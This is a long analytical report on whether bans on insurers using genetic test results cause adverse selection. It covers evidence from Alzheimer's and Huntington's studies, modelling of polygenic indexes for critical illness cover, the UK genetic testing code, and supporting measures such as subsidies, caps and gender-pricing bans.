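Randomised trials of testing for Alzheimer's risk better isolate the effect of learning the result. The test looks for APOE4, a common gene variant that raises the risk of the disease but doesn't make it certain. In one trial, researchers told some participants their result and withheld it from others, then followed 148 mentally healthy people for a year. Participants who learned that they carried the variant changed their long-term care insurance 5.76 times as often as those who received no result. The researchers found no significant differences in purchases of health, life or disability insurance.

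The study had so few participants, divided among carriers, non-carriers and people who were told nothing, that the choices of a handful of people could change the exact ratio. But the pattern is plausible, because someone who develops dementia will need care for years and may live to an ordinary age. A bad result therefore makes long-term care insurance much more attractive and life insurance only slightly more so.

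Florida's law also covers long-term care insurance, where the purchasing studies suggest that adverse selection would appear first. Prince's finding of steady premiums is about life insurance, so it doesn't show whether the long-term care market has changed.

None of this supports an assumption that people buy ten times the average cover. The studies of Huntington's and Alzheimer's counted who held or changed a policy, not how much cover they bought. *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Parkinson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the wider literature for the British insurers' trade body. It found limited research on what people do about insurance after a test, with some signs that adverse selection could occur, though its extent was unclear. Larger policies also cost more, and insurers look more closely at the people who apply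 for them.

### The missing data

In Lombardo's model, a ban's effect is easier to see in claims on policies sold after the ban than in the industry's total claims. Over the first ten years, people who buy because of a test would add less than 1% to total claims, because most claims would still come from policies sold earlier. By the thirtieth year they could add 5%. So even if his pessimistic assumptions were right, total claims in Florida and Canada would look almost normal today. Claims on policies sold after the ban would be about 4% higher in the first decade, and nearly 8% higher among women, who have fewer ordinary claims and account for all the BRCA cases in the model.

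A useful study would therefore compare claims per dollar of cover on policies sold to people of the same age and sex shortly before and shortly after a ban. It would then compare that change with the change in places without a ban. The study would need many policies, because even in a group where an insurer expects 2,500 deaths, chance alone will typically move the number up or down by about 2%, which makes a 4% rise hard to distinguish from luck. Florida is especially hard to study because its law took effect in 2020, when Covid-19 was raising death rates.

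Independent researchers could also ask volunteers who have taken genetic tests what insurance they bought afterwards and how much. Insurers would struggle to do this under a ban. Lombardo points out that a company that may not identify tested customers cannot track their claims separately, so it can't find out whether they are costing it money. Prince cites no study of either kind from Britain, Canada or Florida, and describes the economic effects on insurers as difficult to measure.

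### People who avoid tests

The evidence of the harm that bans aim to prevent is more direct, but it also has gaps. Prince cites a large genomics project in which 13% of the people who declined to take part mentioned discrimination. If four in ten of those invited had declined, for example, those who mentioned discrimination would be about 5% of everyone invited. Others who declined may have had the same worry without mentioning it, and some who mentioned it might have declined anyway.

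Their fear may be out of proportion to the danger. The systematic review *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* found that 48% of the studies it covered described discrimination as real but rare, while 42% documented cases and described them as a serious concern. Huntington's disease appeared often in the second group. Patients may also learn to worry from genetic counsellors. Hoy and Durnin cite a survey in which 84% of counsellors said they raised insurance discrimination as a risk of testing.

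Australia tried a voluntary restriction before its recent ban. The life insurers' trade body promised that, from July 2019, its members would not use genetic results for policies below certain limits, including A$500,000 of death cover. UNSW BusinessThink's *If you get a genetic test* reports that A-GLIMMER, a research project monitoring the effects, concluded that people were still avoiding potentially lifesaving tests and genetic research despite the promise. The limits were lower than the average individual policy, so many ordinary applicants could not rely on the promise. A-GLIMMER also concluded that the industry could not adequately regulate itself, and recommended legislation.

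This is good evidence that weak protection fails to reassure people, but it doesn't establish that a full ban would reassure them. Testing that would require comparing how many people accept tests before and after a ban. Some suggestive evidence comes from Britain, where experts interviewed by Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues thought that insurance was not a primary concern for people considering a test. The experts gave the insurers' code as one reason, but they also pointed to universal healthcare and the small number of people who buy private health insurance, so we can't tell from the interviews how much difference the code made.

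### Why rare variants are an easy case

Adverse selection could still be a practical problem even though bans have done little visible harm, because the bans have mostly applied to information that few customers have. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues examined tests for six groups of conditions and found that British doctors used them only for people they already suspected of being at higher risk, except in the case of coronary heart disease. Home tests reached more people but were generally much less useful.

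Rare variants also cannot easily set off the spiral in which healthy customers leave. The 13 conditions in Lombardo's model together affect fewer than 1 person in 100. If carriers die at five times the ordinary rate, someone who learns that they have none of the variants should lower their estimate of their own risk by only about 3%, which is too little to justify cancelling a policy. A negative result can tell a person from an affected family much more, but few people are in that position. For most customers, a ban on rare-variant tests therefore means a small extra charge to cover carriers who join.

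Lombardo's forecast includes only this charge. He notes that people who test negative might drop their policies and start a spiral of rising premiums, but he does not model this. His model also assumes that carriers' death rates stay high for life in nearly every condition, although some carriers would get treatment because of the test. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues expect that for familial hypercholesterolaemia and heart disease, earlier treatment could make genetic testing less of a risk to insurers over time. Leaving out the spiral could make his forecast too low, and leaving out most of the effect of treatment could make it too high. Both omissions would matter more if most people took tests.

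About half of all customers would learn from a polygenic index that their risk of a given disease is below average, which would give them a reason to leave or buy less. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* says that nobody had modelled this effect when the Canadian Parliament was considering its ban, and that it will probably be modest because the indexes predict less than single-gene tests. Experience so far can't confirm that, because few customers have known their scores.

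Age is a better guide to what can happen when every customer knows the fact that insurers must ignore. Hoy and Durnin describe a period when private health insurers in Australia could not charge older people more. The common price attracted a disproportionate number of older people, while younger and healthier people chose public insurance, and the private plan was no longer viable.

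## What selection would look like with stronger genetic prediction

Like age, a polygenic index would give every customer some information about their own risk. Azevedo and colleagues estimated how much customers could learn from current and future indexes beyond what insurers would already know, and whether that difference could make a market fail. They chose critical illness insurance because its payouts depend directly on diseases that geneticists have studied closely. As many as 100 million people worldwide have this cover.

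### A market in which customers know their index

The data come from UK Biobank, which links DNA and health information on about 500,000 people who joined between the ages of 40 and 69 to their National Health Service records. The researchers kept 446,570 participants of European ancestry and studied seven diseases: three cancers (breast, prostate and colorectal), coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. Real policies list 20 to 50 conditions, but cancers and cardiovascular disease account for about 80% of claims.

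In the simplest contracts, as in the earlier prostate cancer example, a 35-year-old customer buys cover against one disease until age 65. The insurer knows the customer's age, sex, weight, blood pressure, smoking, drinking, education and family history. It also knows facts relevant to the disease, which for breast cancer include the number of children a woman has had. A statistical model uses this information to estimate each customer's risk, and those with 0.75 to 1.25 times the average risk are placed in the standard risk class. The researchers then measured how much the risks within that class differ once customers also know their index.

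The researchers compared four scenarios. In Scenario 1, customers know only the non-genetic facts. In Scenario 2, they also know their current index. In Scenarios 3L and 3U, they know a future index, whose accuracy the researchers set equal to a lower estimate of the disease's heritability in 3L and an upper estimate in 3U.

The lower estimate is *SNP heritability*, the share of variation that a set of mostly common variants accounts for. Geneticists estimate it by measuring how much more alike in disease unrelated people are when their DNA is slightly more alike. The upper estimate is *twin heritability*, which geneticists calculate by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. It reflects rare variants as well as common ones. For prostate cancer, the current index explains 9.9% of the variation, while the two heritability estimates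 are 18% and 57%. These are percentages of the variation in an underlying tendency towards the disease, which is modelled as a continuous quantity that causes illness above a threshold.

Nobody can measure a future index yet, so the researchers simulated one by treating the current index as the future index plus random error. If the future prostate index explains 18% of the variation, up from 9.9% now, then 9.9/18, or 55%, of the variation in the current index is signal and the rest is noise. If it explains 57%, only 17% is signal. For each participant, the researchers drew ten plausible values of the future index, given the current index and everything else they knew about the person, and calculated the risk each value implied.

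### The implicit tax

An insurance market can survive a wide spread of risks, because customers may accept a poor price rather than go without cover. Azevedo and colleagues judged how poor the price would be using a measure from Hendren's *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2013).

Suppose a policy pays $1 if the customer falls ill and charges a premium only if they stay well. For a customer with risk *r*, the insurer expects to pay out *r* and has a 1 − *r* chance of collecting the premium, so it breaks even with a premium of *r*/(1 − *r*). If everyone with a risk of *r* or higher buys the policy, and their average risk is *m*, the insurer needs a premium of *m*/(1 − *m*). The *implicit tax* is the extra amount that the first customer pays, relative to their own fair price:

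t(r) = [*m*/(1 − *m*)] / [*r*/(1 − *r*)] − 1

For example, suppose that all men in the standard class know their current prostate cancer index. A man at the 20th percentile has a risk of 2.1%, and the class average is 5.21%. If the fifth of men below him average 1.5%, the other four-fifths must average (5.21 − 0.2 × 1.5)/0.8, or 6.14%. For a payout of $100,000, his fair premium is 0.021/0.979 of that sum, or $2,145, but a pool of the other four-fifths must charge 0.0614/0.9386, or $6,542. His implicit tax is 6,542/2,145 − 1, or 205%.

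Men with higher risks face a lower tax, because the people above them are not so much riskier than they are. At the 80th percentile, where a man's risk is 7.7%, the tax is about 60%. The researchers summarise each contract by the lowest tax that anyone up to the 80th percentile faces. A pool that includes the riskiest fifth can exist only if at least one customer is willing to pay this much extra.

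Hendren proved that insurers cannot profitably sell any policy or menu of policies if no customer is willing to pay the implicit tax at their own level of risk. How much people will pay depends on how badly the loss would hurt them. Hendren calculates that someone with moderate risk aversion would pay a 37% mark-up to insure against a loss that cuts their spending by 10%. With logarithmic utility, someone with $100 who could lose $80 would pay up to 400% extra for the first bit of cover, because a dollar would be worth five times as much to them after the loss.

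To measure the tax in practice, Hendren used a survey that asked older Americans to estimate their chances of events such as entering a nursing home or dying. He tested whether their answers helped predict what happened to them, after accounting for the information available to insurers. He then compared people whom insurers would accept with people they would reject because of conditions such as a past stroke. Across long-term care, disability and life insurance, the implicit tax was 7–35% for people who could buy cover and 43–83% for people who could not. Azevedo and colleagues call these working and unravelled markets, although "unravelled" here describes a group that insurers refuse at any price, whether or not it once had a healthy market.

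The border between the two ranges is uncertain because the figures on either side of it, 35% and 43%, both come from life insurance, and Hendren could not statistically distinguish them. In the other insurance markets, the figures are 7% and 16% for the working markets and 66% and 83% for the unravelled ones. A tax of 200% is therefore a much stronger sign of unravelling than a tax of 45%.

### Results for each disease

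For prostate cancer, the implicit tax is 6.3% when customers know only the non-genetic facts and 59.8% when everyone knows their current genetic index. With a future index, it is forecast to be between 86.8% and 426.9%. Under the lower forecast, risk within the standard class runs from 0.4% for a man at the 5th percentile to 16.5% for a man at the 95th, yet both pay the same price. Under the upper forecast, the risk is negligible at the 5th percentile and 31.4% at the 95th.

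The researchers also calculated that the tax would be 27.6% if insurers charged every man the same price, ignoring even age and family history, and customers knew only those facts. So for prostate cancer, there would be more selection if every man knew his score on today's index than if insurers abolished underwriting and no man knew his score.

| Contract | Scenario 1: no index | Scenario 2: current index | Scenario 3L: future index, lower | Scenario 3U: future index, upper |
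|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.0% | 117.9% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| Breast cancer | 7.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 109.8% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6.3% | 17.9% | 64.9% | 134.2% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6.3% | 26.5% | 61.5% | 410.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 6.3% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 426.9% |
| Schizophrenia | 5.8% | 42.1% | 178.3% | over 1,000% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 5.8% | 37.0% | 71.4% | over 1,000% |
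| All diseases, men | 8.9% | 30.8% | 54.4% | 243.9% |
| All diseases, women | 9.0% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 145.6% |

The differences between diseases depend mainly on how much an index adds to what the insurer already knows. For coronary artery disease, the non-genetic facts explain 36.8% of the variation, and adding the current index raises this to only 37.8%. Some of the inherited risk already shows up in blood pressure, weight and family history, so the insurer can charge for it without a DNA test. For prostate cancer, adding the index raises the figure from 22.9% to 31.2%. An index that predicts well can therefore cause little selection if the insurer's questions capture the same risk.

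The rarity of a disease also affects the figures. The breast cancer index adds more than twice as much predictive power as the schizophrenia index, but the tax is higher for schizophrenia. When a disease is very rare, the fair price for most customers is close to zero, so a small difference in dollars becomes a huge percentage. Only about 0.1% of the standard class would develop Alzheimer's disease by 65, so the average fair premium for $100,000 of cover would total about $100 over all 30 years. Few buyers would give up valuable cover over a large percentage increase in such a small sum.

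By the same measure, rare, high-risk variants cause little selection, because the few carriers barely raise the average risk. If a variant raises the risk of a disease from 5% to 50% and one customer in 300 carries it, the average risk is 5.15%, so a non-carrier's implicit tax is only 3%.

### Policies that cover several diseases

Most people will score high for some diseases and low for others, and *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* argues that this makes adverse selection less of a concern. If so, a policy that covers many diseases should be less vulnerable to adverse selection than a policy that covers one.

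This is right in theory, but differences remain. Relative to its average, total risk across six diseases varies about 41% (1/√6) as much as the risk of a single disease if the diseases are equally common, their risks vary equally, and a person's risk of one is unrelated to their risk of another.

Azevedo and colleagues tested bundled contracts that pay once, when the customer develops any of the covered diseases. The men's contract excludes breast cancer and the women's excludes prostate cancer. With current indexes, the implicit tax is 30.8% for men and 26.7% for women, both within Hendren's range for working markets. On the lower forecast, it rises to 54.4% and 45.6%, both in the range for unravelled markets but close to its uncertain border. On the upper forecast, it reaches 243.9% and 145.6%. A man at the 5th percentile would then have a 0.7% chance of claiming by the age of 65, compared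 with 91.3% for a man at the 95th. Bundling could plausibly save the market if future indexes only reach the lower forecast, but other measures would also be needed if they reached the upper one.

### How many people would still buy

The implicit tax leaves out differences in how much customers dislike risk. To include these differences, the researchers built a market model using the US Health and Retirement Study, whose participants had answered questions about choosing between safe and risky jobs. The model covers a contract for heart conditions, and the researchers set its costs so that 30% of customers, roughly as in Britain, buy it before anyone knows their index. The share falls to 21.4% when customers learn their current index and to zero when they learn either future index.

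The last result depends heavily on how small the gains from insurance were to begin with. In the model, described in an online appendix by Azevedo and colleagues, a heart condition cuts a customer's spending by 12.5%. The insurer has a fixed cost of 26 cents for each dollar of cover, on top of expected claims. The most that a customer will pay per dollar of cover, *u*, satisfies

*u*/(1 − *u*) = [π/(1 − π)] × 0.875^(−γ)

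where π is their risk and γ measures how much they dislike risk. Most participants had a γ between 6 and 10. Take a customer in the middle of that range, with a γ of 8 and a typical risk of 24%. The right-hand side is 0.316 × 2.91, or 0.92, so the customer would pay up to 48 cents. But the cover costs the insurer 24 + 26 = 50 cents, so this customer stays uninsured even when there is no adverse selection.

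Only customers who are more cautious or at somewhat higher risk buy, and most of them gain little, so a small price rise drives them away. According to the appendix, the fixed cost is relatively high and the losses from selection are correspondingly small. The model supports the prediction that fewer people would buy insurance, but the complete collapse may not occur where customers value cover well above its cost.

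These results all assume that every customer knows their index. When the researchers assumed that only 10% do, there was little selection, however accurate the index was. At 50%, the implicit tax remained high for all the single-disease contracts with future indexes. For the bundled contracts, the tax was just below the unravelled range on the lower forecast and within that range on the upper one. A market can therefore withstand very accurate predictions if few customers use them. It can also withstand widespread use if the predictions are only as good as today's and the policy covers many diseases.

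### How far to trust the forecast

Heritability sets a rough ceiling on an index's accuracy, but it can't be used to predict when, or whether, researchers will reach that ceiling. For type 2 diabetes, the lower estimate of heritability is 19.6% and the upper estimate is 72%. The lower estimate excludes variants the studies did not measure. The upper estimate relies on the assumption that identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins only because their DNA is more similar, so it may be too high if families also treat identical twins more alike.

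The current prostate cancer index draws on a study that included 79,148 men with the disease. For a rough calculation, suppose that the error in an index is inversely proportional to the size of the study. Four times as many participants would then raise the index's accuracy from 9.9% to about 15% if the ceiling is 18%, or to about 26% if the ceiling is 57%. Researchers would need about 580,000 men with prostate cancer in the first case and 3.4 million in the second to get nine-tenths of the way to the ceiling. Even the second figure may be too optimistic, because reaching the upper forecast would also require measuring rare variants that current indexes leave out.

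Azevedo and colleagues give no date for either forecast. UK Biobank lists a project led by Azevedo, begun in February 2026, that aims to estimate how accurate indexes would become with larger studies. Its results should be more useful to a regulator than heritability alone, because they could link the level of selection to a feasible study size.

The model probably exaggerates selection because it assumes that customers make full use of their private knowledge, correctly combining their index with their age, family history and other risk factors. Some testing companies and online calculators already produce a combined estimate, but customers must still understand it, trust it and act on it. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* notes that a person's score can change as methods and data improve, which gives a careful customer a reason not to cancel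 a policy over a single result. Hendren's benchmarks, by contrast, measure what people already believed about their own risk, so comparing the model's figures with them may make genetic knowledge look more disruptive than it would be.

Other simplifications may make the estimates too low. The study had no data on the same people at both 35 and 65, so it adjusted factors such as blood pressure to the values expected at 65. The simulated insurer therefore has information about a customer's later health that a real insurer could not have at the time of sale. Against a real insurer, the customer's genetic information would probably be a larger advantage. However, insurers' non-genetic predictions may improve over the years, which would reduce that advantage.

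More than 80% of the data used to build genetic indexes comes from European populations, so selection in a population of mixed ancestry would probably be weaker at first than these results suggest. But low-risk customers of European ancestry would find it easier to tell that the common price was bad value for them, and leave. Equally low-risk customers of other ancestries might stay and pay the higher price because their tests were less informative.

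### Life insurance

Most of the political argument over genetic bans concerns life insurance, for which the evidence is less complete. In *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting*, Karlsson Linnér and Koellinger (2022) examined whether genetic indexes for common diseases and causes of early death could improve on a life insurer's ordinary information. After adjusting for this information, they found that the tenth of people with the highest total genetic risk had a median lifespan 2.6 years shorter. Death rates roughly double every eight years in later adulthood, so this difference corresponds to a death rate about 25% higher.

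An earlier version, Karlsson Linnér and Koellinger's *Genetic risk scores of disease and mortality capture differences in longevity* (2020), used 27 genetic indexes for 9,272 older Americans and found a difference in lifespan of up to 4.5 years. At least 2.4 years of that remained after adjusting for lifestyle, diagnosed illness and social circumstances. This suggests that an insurer can already see much of the difference without a DNA test, although it would find fewer diagnoses to go on when assessing a 35-year-old.

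Nobody told the participants their scores, so the study cannot show how people would respond to them. Participants with higher genetic risk did expect to die sooner, probably because some were already ill. Yet they were no more likely to have life insurance, and they had held long-term care insurance for slightly less time. People who vaguely knew they were at higher risk therefore did not buy more insurance, although some may have been unable to afford it or may have failed an insurer's health checks.

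These findings show that an index could help a life insurer set prices, but not that customers' knowledge of it would break the market, which neither version measured. A life insurance pool may also be safer than a critical illness pool in the long run. Twin studies put the heritability of adult lifespan at about 25%, well below the upper estimates for any of the seven diseases, and existing indexes of lifespan predict much less than that. Death by a certain age can also have many causes, including accidents, so a high genetic risk of one can be partly offset by a low risk of another, as in a bundled critical illness contract.

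### Why existing bans have caused so little trouble

Existing bans have caused little trouble, which is consistent with the forecast because they have mostly restricted information about rare variants, and few customers have known their polygenic index. The 10% scenario produces little selection, and it may overstate how many customers know their index today. Even if everyone knew their current index, a policy covering all the main diseases would remain in the range where Hendren found working markets. In a recent survey, US critical illness insurers reported that claims were at or below the level they expected.

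This record would therefore look much the same whether the forecast was right or wrong. It is evidence against claims that any genetic ban will quickly ruin insurers, but we cannot use it to predict what would happen if half of all customers knew an accurate index. The share of customers who know their index could grow faster than the science improves. Tens of millions of people have bought home ancestry tests, and the leading companies now sell disease predictions alongside them, often for less than $150. Britain's National Health Service has begun trials that could give millions of patients their scores.

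Selection would take years to show up in claims. Among UK Biobank participants, the average age of onset was 67 for prostate cancer and nearly 63 for coronary artery disease, so a policy sold to a 35-year-old might not produce a claim for decades. Regulators would learn of selection sooner from independent surveys of what insurance people buy after seeing a polygenic index.

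## Market arrangements that let a ban survive

Low-risk customers who dislike a common price can go without insurance, buy less of it, move to an insurer with healthier customers, or prove that they are low risks and ask for a discount. Most arrangements that support a ban prevent only some of these responses, so a ban may need several arrangements at once.

### Compulsory cover and public provision

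The simplest way to stop low-risk people from going without insurance is to make it compulsory. Most countries do this for motor liability, so careful drivers can't cancel when careless ones push up the price, unless they give up driving. But compulsion also forces some people to buy cover they value at less than its price. This would be a serious drawback for life insurance, because a single person with no dependants may have no use for it.

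Compulsory purchase protects a ban less when customers can choose among policies. Britain used to require people with tax-favoured pension savings to turn most of the money into an annuity, which pays an income for life. Women live longer on average, so their annuities cost more to provide, and a ban on sex-based pricing makes men subsidise them. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) modelled the effects of such a ban on this market in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*. They estimated that letting insurers redesign their contracts after the ban would undo up to half of the redistribution from men to women that would occur under a single standard contract, like a state pension.

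Insurers can give men a better deal on annuities, without asking anyone's sex, by varying the timing of payments. Suppose one annuity pays £1,000 a year for life, and another pays £1,150 a year for ten years and £700 a year after that. Ignoring interest, someone who lives for ten years gets £10,000 from the first and £11,500 from the second. Someone who lives for 25 years gets £25,000 from the first and £22,000 from the second. People who expect to die early choose the second annuity, and more of them are men.

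Even so, at least half of the redistribution survived in the model. By contrast, in the simplest voluntary market, a ban did not help high-risk buyers once low-risk buyers had left. Requiring everyone to buy therefore helps a great deal, but it works best when the law also sets the contract's terms.

If the government pays everyone the same benefit out of taxes, low-risk people cannot choose less of it or switch to a cheaper provider. The benefit doesn't need to cover the whole loss. In the earlier two-type market with the sharp predictor, if the state covered half the loss and insurers priced cover for the rest by risk, the arrangement would be worth 87.9 to people who did not know their type, compared with 83.6 under risk pricing alone and 88.8 under compulsory full cover. The drawbacks are higher taxes, a standard benefit that suits some people badly, and expensive extra cover for high-risk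 people.

### Common pricing in US health insurance

The United States restricts health insurers far more than any ban on using genetic information would. Since 2014, companies that sell health insurance to individuals and small employers have had to accept every applicant. They may vary the price only by age, tobacco use, location and the number of people covered, so they cannot charge people more for having cancer or a gene that might cause it.

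Subsidies help to keep healthy people in this market. An eligible household pays a set share of its income towards a benchmark policy, and the federal government pays the rest. If the household's share is $3,000 and the policy costs $8,000, the subsidy is $5,000. If sicker customers push the price up to $9,000, the subsidy rises to $6,000 and the household still pays $3,000. Subsidised customers therefore have no reason to leave when the price rises, which stops the spiral. Taxpayers fund the subsidies, and low-risk people still owe their share of the tax if they cancel their policies.

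The law also fined people who went without cover, until Congress cut the fine to zero starting in 2019. Sign-ups through the official marketplaces fell only slightly, from 11.8 million for 2018 to 11.4 million for 2019. Many people who earned too much to get a subsidy had already left when premiums jumped in 2017 and 2018. This suggests that subsidies did more than the fine to keep people in the market, although the fine was small compared with the price of a policy.

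Even with subsidies, insurers still compete for healthy customers. Suppose two insurers have the same number of customers, who cost an average of $3,000 a year at the first and $7,000 at the second. The first can charge much less, and healthy people will leave the second to join it. *Risk adjustment* makes the first insurer pay the second $2,000 per customer, so both have costs of $5,000 per customer. The first insurer can no longer offer a low price just because its customers are healthy, and neither company gains by avoiding the sick.

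The regulator calculates the payments between insurers from customers' age, sex and diagnoses, so they are only as accurate as its predictions. If an insurer can identify people whom the formula expects to cost $3,000 but who will cost $2,500, it can make $500 on each by designing a policy that appeals to them. A better formula would remove this profit, but it might need the same genetic information that the insurer is forbidden to use. The regulator could use that information in its formula without letting insurers use it to set prices, but customers would have to trust the regulator with it.

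### Waiting periods

Most Americans can buy an individual health policy only during a yearly enrolment period, or after an event such as losing a job. Without this limit, healthy people could wait until they became ill to buy insurance. Australia's private health insurers may make new customers wait 12 months before covering a condition they already have. These rules discourage low-risk customers from leaving, because they could not get cover again as soon as they needed it. They also keep premiums down by deterring people who would join only to make a claim.

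Waiting periods work poorly against genetic knowledge, which can give decades of warning. A man who learns at 35 that he has a high risk of prostate cancer can easily wait a year, or even five, for his cover to begin. A waiting period long enough to deter him would leave every other new customer without protection for much of their working life.

### Why life and critical illness insurance lack these supports

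People can usually go without life and critical illness insurance, and governments do not normally subsidise it the way the US subsidises health insurance. Customers also choose how much cover to buy, so someone with a bad genetic result can buy a life policy ten times larger than they would otherwise have wanted. Health insurance leaves less room for this because payouts are tied to the cost of treatment.

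Risk adjustment would also be difficult in life insurance. Health insurers learn about new diagnoses each year, so a regulator can compensate them soon after a customer falls ill. A life insurer may not learn for decades that a customer was a high risk. To compensate the insurer at the time of sale, the regulator would have to know the customer's genetic risk. Insurers could instead pay claims for certain inherited diseases from a common fund. That would protect a company that attracted many carriers, but the industry as a whole would still have to charge low-risk customers for those claims.

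### Policy caps and the British code

A cap on the size of protected policies limits how much cover people with bad test results can buy without disclosing those results. It also limits the extra charge that might drive low-risk customers away, though it doesn't prevent them from leaving. In Lombardo's American forecast, much of the cost of a ban came from the assumption that genetic carriers buy very large policies.

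The UK government's code sets these limits:

| Type of insurance | Limit per person | Predictive tests that insurers may ask about above the limit |
|---|---:|---|
| Life | £500,000 | Huntington's disease |
| Critical illness | £300,000 | None |
| Income protection | £30,000 a year | None |

Customers cannot avoid the life insurance limit by splitting their cover among companies. Under Legal & General's *Our Genetic Testing code of practice*, the total includes any life insurance the applicant already has with any provider.

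However, the limits in the table apply only to Huntington's, a rare disease and the only approved condition. Someone with a BRCA variant can buy £2 million of life insurance without disclosing the test result, although the insurer can still ask about family history. According to the UK government, insurers have not applied to add another condition in more than 20 years. Britain's stable market is therefore weak evidence that caps work, because the cap affects so few people.

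Even above £500,000, insurers may not ask for a Huntington's result that the applicant obtained only through research, or for a relative's result. They also promise not to impose disproportionate terms. The Centre for Personalised Medicine's *The changing landscape of genetics and insurance in the UK* (2024) records several objections to singling out Huntington's. Some forms of the genetic change do not always cause the disease. Participants at the centre's workshop also said that people who had tested negative, and even unrelated spouses of patients, had faced higher premiums. Treatment could further weaken the case for the exception, since a gene therapy slowed the disease by an average of 75% over three years in an early trial reported in 2025. The exception probably has little effect on the wider pool, because so few people carry the mutation, but it can matter greatly to an affected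 family.

The life insurance limit has stayed at £500,000 since 2001, while British consumer prices have risen by roughly 80%. The UK government found that 96% of new life policies were below the limit in 2020. By 2024 that share had fallen to 93%, and the share of income protection policies below their limit had fallen from 92% to 84%. If the government leaves the limits unchanged, inflation will slowly reduce the share of customers who are protected.

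The code does not mention polygenic scores. It defines a genetic test as one that "looks for a particular gene variant", which poorly describes a score built from a million variants. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Results of the Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance call for evidence* (2024), some respondents said it was unclear how to classify these scores, although no polygenic score can diagnose a disease. If a score counts as a predictive test, insurers are not allowed to ask for it at any level of cover.

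Insurers would struggle to change this. To add a condition, they must show that people with a particular variant have a high probability of developing it, and that customers' private knowledge would materially affect premiums. A polygenic index could meet the second requirement but not the first. A March 2026 amendment published by the UK government also requires any application to include relevant research and ethical considerations.

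A cap would be a poor remedy in any case. In 2024, 99% of critical illness policies were below £300,000, so insurers could have used an approved index for only about 1% of policies. The main danger from such an index is that people with good scores will cancel or reduce ordinary policies, and a cap does not stop them. Prince recommends a cap to US legislators as a compromise if they reject a full ban, because it would protect insurers against very large purchases, but that argument is much stronger for rare variants than for an index.

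The code also protects British insurers because it is voluntary and allows them to reopen the agreement if adverse selection threatens their ability to offer affordable cover. This reduces their risk, but customers can rely less on the ban, since they may take a test decades before they apply for insurance.

### Bans on sex-based pricing

Nearly all customers know their sex, so when insurers are banned from using it, low-risk customers have all the information they need to leave. In the Test-Achats ruling of March 2011, the European Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let EU countries allow different prices for men and women. According to the European Commission's *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance* (2012), insurers had to charge men and women the same price for new contracts from 21 December 2012, but they could still use other risk factors, such as driving behaviour.

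Germany's insurance association commissioned the consultancy Oxera to forecast the effects. According to Life Insurance International, Oxera estimated that 40-year-old women could pay at least 30% more for term life insurance and 20-year-old women at least 11% more for motor insurance. Men aged 65 could receive at least 5% less income from an annuity.

Insurers in the EU still sell all three products. Drivers had little choice about buying cover, because motor liability insurance is compulsory, but life insurance is voluntary. A 30% surcharge is within the range that Hendren found in working markets, whereas the forecasts for future polygenic indexes were above it. The EU market's survival therefore shows that a voluntary pool can withstand a ban on using a fact everyone knows, but only when that fact makes a moderate difference to the price.

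*The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (Huang and Salm, 2018) studies German health insurance. Most Germans belong to the public system, but some, including many self-employed people, can choose private insurance instead. Before the ban, private insurers charged women more than men because women's healthcare costs more on average. After the ban, women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. The ban did not affect the difference between the sexes in switching back.

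Huang and Salm point out that this made the private pool more expensive and the public pool cheaper. It also reduced selection across the two systems, because private insurers had previously attracted a disproportionate share of low-cost customers. Whether a ban worsens adverse selection can thus depend on which pools we count. Huang and Salm found no effect on civil servants, whose employers subsidise private insurance so heavily that it was already the better deal. This is further evidence that a large enough subsidy can keep a price change from affecting people's choices.

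Men and women may still pay different average prices after a ban on pricing by sex. Men's car insurance might cost more because they drive further, or because the insurer's other variables now act as proxies for sex. In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) used a motor insurer's data to separate these explanations. They compared prices from a formula that omits sex with prices from one in which the other variables cannot act as proxies for it.

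### When lucky customers volunteer their results

A ban can also fail because customers volunteer the forbidden information, even if insurers never ask for it. Suppose everyone has taken a test, and insurers may lower the price for anyone who discloses a good result. In the earlier market, where risks were spread evenly from 0 to 28%, the common price was 11.2. Everyone with a risk below 14% would save money by disclosing it. Those who stayed silent would then have an average risk of 21%, and their price would rise to 16.8. People with risks between 14% and 21% would now save money by disclosing too. This would continue until only the people at the highest risk had nothing to gain by disclosing, and everyone paid a price that matched their own risk.

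Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argue that if sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost, buyers will assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. In the same way, a customer's silence about a test suggests a bad result.

Silence is less revealing when many people have not taken a test. Let *q* be the share of customers who know their exact risk. If they disclose whenever it lowers their price, and everyone continues to buy full cover, the price for silent customers settles at

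22.4 × (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

| Share of customers with a result | Price for silent customers |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 13.1 |
| 90% | 17.0 |
| 100% | 22.4 |

If one customer in ten has a test result, untested people pay about 3% more than the original 11.2. If nine in ten have one, untested people pay about 52% more, which gives them a strong reason to take a test, because they can reveal a good result and hide a bad one. A rule that allows disclosure only when it helps the customer may therefore serve one purpose of a genetic ban, encouraging testing, while defeating another, sharing risk.

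Australia's Act contains such an exception. Under the text on the Federal Register of Legislation, an insurer may use a volunteered result if the customer consents in writing and its use does not disadvantage anyone insured or due to benefit under that contract. The test does not cover other customers, who may pay more once people with good results stop paying the standard price. The insurer could raise that price as claims from the remaining customers increased, without treating any individual's silence as suspicious.

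But the insurer must not have solicited the result. Under the Act, soliciting includes offering an incentive for the result or encouraging someone to provide it, so an insurer that advertised a discount for good polygenic scores would probably break this condition. The exception is therefore least likely to undermine the ban while few customers have accurate results and insurers cannot promote discounts. Customers could still learn about discounts from brokers, testing companies or each other.

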